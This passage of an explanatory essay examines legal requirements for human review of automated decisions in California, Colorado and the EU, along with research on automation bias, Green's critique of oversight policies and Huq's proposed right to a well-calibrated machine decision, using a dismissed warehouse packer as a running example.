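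California's privacy rules on automated decisions set a second test, which larger businesses must meet from January 2027. The rules cover software if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. This is close to the British test. If the packer's manager did not meet California's test, the company should have told the packer about the software in advance, and either let him opt out of automated treatment or let him appeal to a human who could overturn the decision. Giving the notices SB 947 requires does not exempt a company from the privacy rules, according to National Law Review.

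### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado puts human review after the decision. Its AI Act of 2024 would have let people appeal an adverse decision to a human where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the Act and then replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which also appears to provide for later review on request. In Colorado, the manager's quick approval would therefore matter less than whether the packer complained and how the complaint was handled.

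The new Colorado law is due to take effect in January 2027, so the attorney general can't enforce it yet. The federal government may also challenge it. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order in which he criticised Colorado's 2024 Act and told the Justice Department to contest state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal the new law, but a lawsuit could delay it.

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a company that sells a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the employer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for dismissals and other listed uses.

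An authority investigating the packer's case under the AI Act would ask whether his manager had training and a real option to say no. Article 14 doesn't require her to examine each dismissal, so a company might comply by giving her a well-designed way to reject dismissals, even if she never uses it. The GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions would still apply to an employer in the EU, and is more likely to help the packer.

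### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Nearly all of these laws assume that a suitable person with enough authority can catch a machine's mistakes. Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that called for human oversight. His argument, set out in steps, runs roughly like this:

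1. A government should use a flawed or disputed algorithm only if something reliably prevents the harm its mistakes would cause.
2. Oversight policies give this job to the official who receives the output.
3. People can't do the job reliably. They accept bad advice, and they also reject good advice.
4. So a duty to have a human reviewer does not reliably prevent the harm.
5. But the duty makes the algorithm look safe, so governments adopt tools that they would otherwise have had to defend or abandon.
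6. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the official who had the final say.
7. A duty of human oversight can therefore protect a bad tool, and the people who chose it, better than it protects the public.

Green wrote about governments, but most of the steps apply equally to the warehouse. The third step is the most important, and researchers have tested it more than the others.

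### What people do when the machine is wrong

Automation bias was a concern in aviation long before courts used risk scores. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor accurate gauges in a simulated flight. Some students also had a computer that announced most of the events they had to respond to. When it failed to announce an event, they responded 59% of the time, while students without the computer responded to the same events 97% of the time.

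Professionals also make mistakes when software gives them wrong advice. Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies of clinical software in 2012 and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. In a 2023 experiment on mammograms, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions they said came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 45%.

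Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that American judges rely too heavily on risk scores, partly because Virginia's judges seemed to use them less over time. Their review also describes an experiment in which people who saw an algorithm's advice about a defendant changed their prediction in only 7% of cases.

This evidence covers only a few simple tools, nearly all in the United States. The findings on judges are also a poor guide to how a warehouse manager will behave, because judges are unusually independent. Nobody can easily discipline a judge for ignoring a points table, whereas the manager may have to justify ignoring the software to the employer who bought it.

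The bail judges who overrode good recommendations showed that a reviewer without automation bias can still be a poor safeguard. Suppose software recommends 1,000 dismissals and 50 are wrong. A manager catches 60% of the wrong ones (30), but she also overturns 4% of the correct ones (38).

| | Software with 50 errors | Software with 10 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dismissals she prevents | 30 | 6 |
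| Correct recommendations she overturns | 38 | About 40 |
| Total errors after her review | 58 | About 44 |

The total rises in both columns. In general, if e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the share of those she catches, and f the share of correct ones she overturns, her review reduces errors only when ed > (1 − e)f. As the software improves, she has fewer errors to catch but no fewer correct results to overturn by mistake.

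But if wrongly dismissing someone is five times as bad as keeping a worker who is often late, her review of the first program is worth having, because it prevents 150 units of harm and causes 38. With the better program, her review prevents 30 units and causes about 40. Green's third step is therefore too general. Whether an imperfect reviewer helps depends on how often the software is wrong and how much each kind of error matters, so an employer can't know without measuring both.

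### College admissions and arbitrary scores

A score can also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the applicant. Two equally good models may rate the same person differently because their designers used slightly different data. If human review is a real safeguard, the decision shouldn't depend on which model the office installed.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this at a highly selective American university. In the 2022 admissions cycle, officers saw a score from 1 to 10 for each of 19,545 applicants. The researchers had built two models the same way, but trained one on a single year of past applications and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73% of applicants. Officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

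If this arbitrary variation affected officers' decisions, applicants would get in more often when officers saw the higher of two conflicting scores. About 4.4% got in when officers saw the higher score, and about 4.0% when they saw the lower. Chance could easily explain a difference that small, and the difference didn't grow consistently as the two scores moved further apart.

The result is less reassuring than it looks. Only about 4% of these applicants get in, so an increase of one percentage point would improve a person's chances by about a quarter. The data rule out only effects much larger than one point, which Lee and colleagues treat as ruling out substantial sensitivity.

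The experiment also doesn't show that the officers corrected anything. They may have taken the scores seriously and discounted small differences, or they may have given the scores little attention, and the researchers could not tell which. Applicants with higher scores did get in more often, but both models had learned to predict the office's own past decisions, so this would happen even if every officer ignored the score.

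The office had set up the tool in a way that made deference less likely. Officers used the score to decide which applications to read first or to notice ones they might have overlooked. The office set no cut-off score for rejecting applicants, and experienced staff read recommendation letters that the models did not use. Many of the hiring managers in the ICO's report, by contrast, seem to have used scores to decide whose application not to read. These arrangements may explain the difference between the two groups more than their skill does, though the experiment did not vary the arrangements.

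Experts who depart from a tool's advice can also introduce their own bias. Lee and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Albright found that when Kentucky made a tool's bail recommendation the default, judges overrode it to set harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

### Proof before use

Some evidence supports Green's fifth step, that the promise of a reviewer makes a doubtful tool easier to accept. In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova found that adding a human monitor made people more willing to use an automated decision but made the decision less accurate. Lee and colleagues note that monitors in the study were also less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations. Whether a legal duty to provide a reviewer has the same effect on governments depends on what they would do without that duty. An agency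 might abandon the tool, as Green hopes, or run it with no human at all, as Australia did with Robodebt.

Blame does not always shift the way he describes either. In the chemotherapy experiments, people were fairly lenient towards a doctor who followed bad advice from software. His sixth step is more convincing where a contract or manual assigns the final decision to someone who has no time to make it.

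Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price make a different objection in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. A reviewer may also keep a service running when the software fails, explain a decision to the person it affects, or slow the process down. They argue that lawmakers should decide which of these jobs they want done and then give the reviewer what she needs to do it. The packer's manager might be bad at detecting errors and still be useful as someone the packer can talk to. But that doesn't justify a law that relies on reviewers to catch errors.

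Green would move the burden to the agency, which would have to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate for that decision and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the case for the tool, through some democratic process, before anyone used it. If the evidence showed that officials couldn't catch the tool's errors, the agency would have to improve the tool, change the officials' job or do without the tool.

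An employer could test its reviewers in much the same way, by mixing 50 recommendations it knows to be wrong into a batch of real ones and counting how many the managers catch before any take effect. If they catch 15, the review stops roughly 30% of errors of that kind. Airport security agencies already do something similar when they insert images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. A regulator would learn much more from such a test than from a policy stating that managers have authority to disagree.

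This approach has drawbacks. Delay protects people from a bad tool, but it also prolongs the practice the tool would replace, and some bail judges did worse than a lottery. Proof is harder to get when nobody can observe the outcome, as with defendants who stay in jail, and the results of a test before launch can go out of date as the population or the staff change. Officials might also produce a long report that nobody reads. These are good reasons to match the amount of proof to the harm a mistake would do and to repeat the tests later, but they don't justify skipping the test for dismissals, since an employer could run one in a week.

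### A human decision or a well-calibrated one

Some people would object to an automated dismissal even if a test showed that the software was more accurate than any manager, because they think a person is entitled to a human decision. Part of their argument is about dignity, since a machine can't recognise what losing a livelihood means to someone. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend a version of this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), arguing that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be open to judgement. Software doesn't meet that condition because, unlike a human judge, it could never become a defendant.

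The packer also has an interest in being heard and in getting reasons. He can tell the people deciding why he was late, which they do not know. If they reject his explanation, he can ask why, and someone has to defend the answer to him in person.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq examined these claims in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and found that none of them supports a general right. People are often less accurate than machines. Officials already make many decisions without hearing from the person affected, and their real reasons can be as hard to discover as a program's. The complaint that machines judge people by group averages also applies to human judges, as the argument over Eric Loomis's sentence showed. Huq thinks the law should usually provide a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. People could enforce this right in court, and it would cover fairness and privacy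 as well as accuracy.

A risk score is well calibrated if the stated risks match what happens, so that about 30 of every 100 people with a 30% risk go on to offend. A right to a well-calibrated score would have practical value, because Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few studies of risk scores check calibration. But calibration alone is a weak guarantee. If 30% of all defendants reoffend, a formula that gives every defendant a 30% risk is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't distinguish higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

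A calibrated tool can also make unequal mistakes across groups. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of those the tool labels "high risk" reoffend, and 20% of those it labels "low risk" do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 500 | 250 |
| Would not reoffend | 600 | 700 |
| Of those, labelled high risk | 200 (33%) | 100 (14%) |

The labels mean the same thing in both groups, yet a harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to get the worse label. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that when groups reoffend at different rates, a tool can't satisfy every measure of fairness at once, except in highly unusual circumstances. A court enforcing Huq's right would therefore have to choose between measures, even with a better model.

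His argument is stronger against a right to have a human make every decision than against the packer's more modest claim to be heard before he loses his job. Even a perfectly calibrated program would have recommended dismissing him, because most workers with eleven late arrivals don't have an email that excuses nine of them. The US Supreme Court recognised a similar claim in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), when it held that before a welfare agency stops a recipient's benefits, it must let him put his case in person to an impartial decision-maker who gives reasons. An agency could follow that rule and still use a formula to choose which cases to look at.
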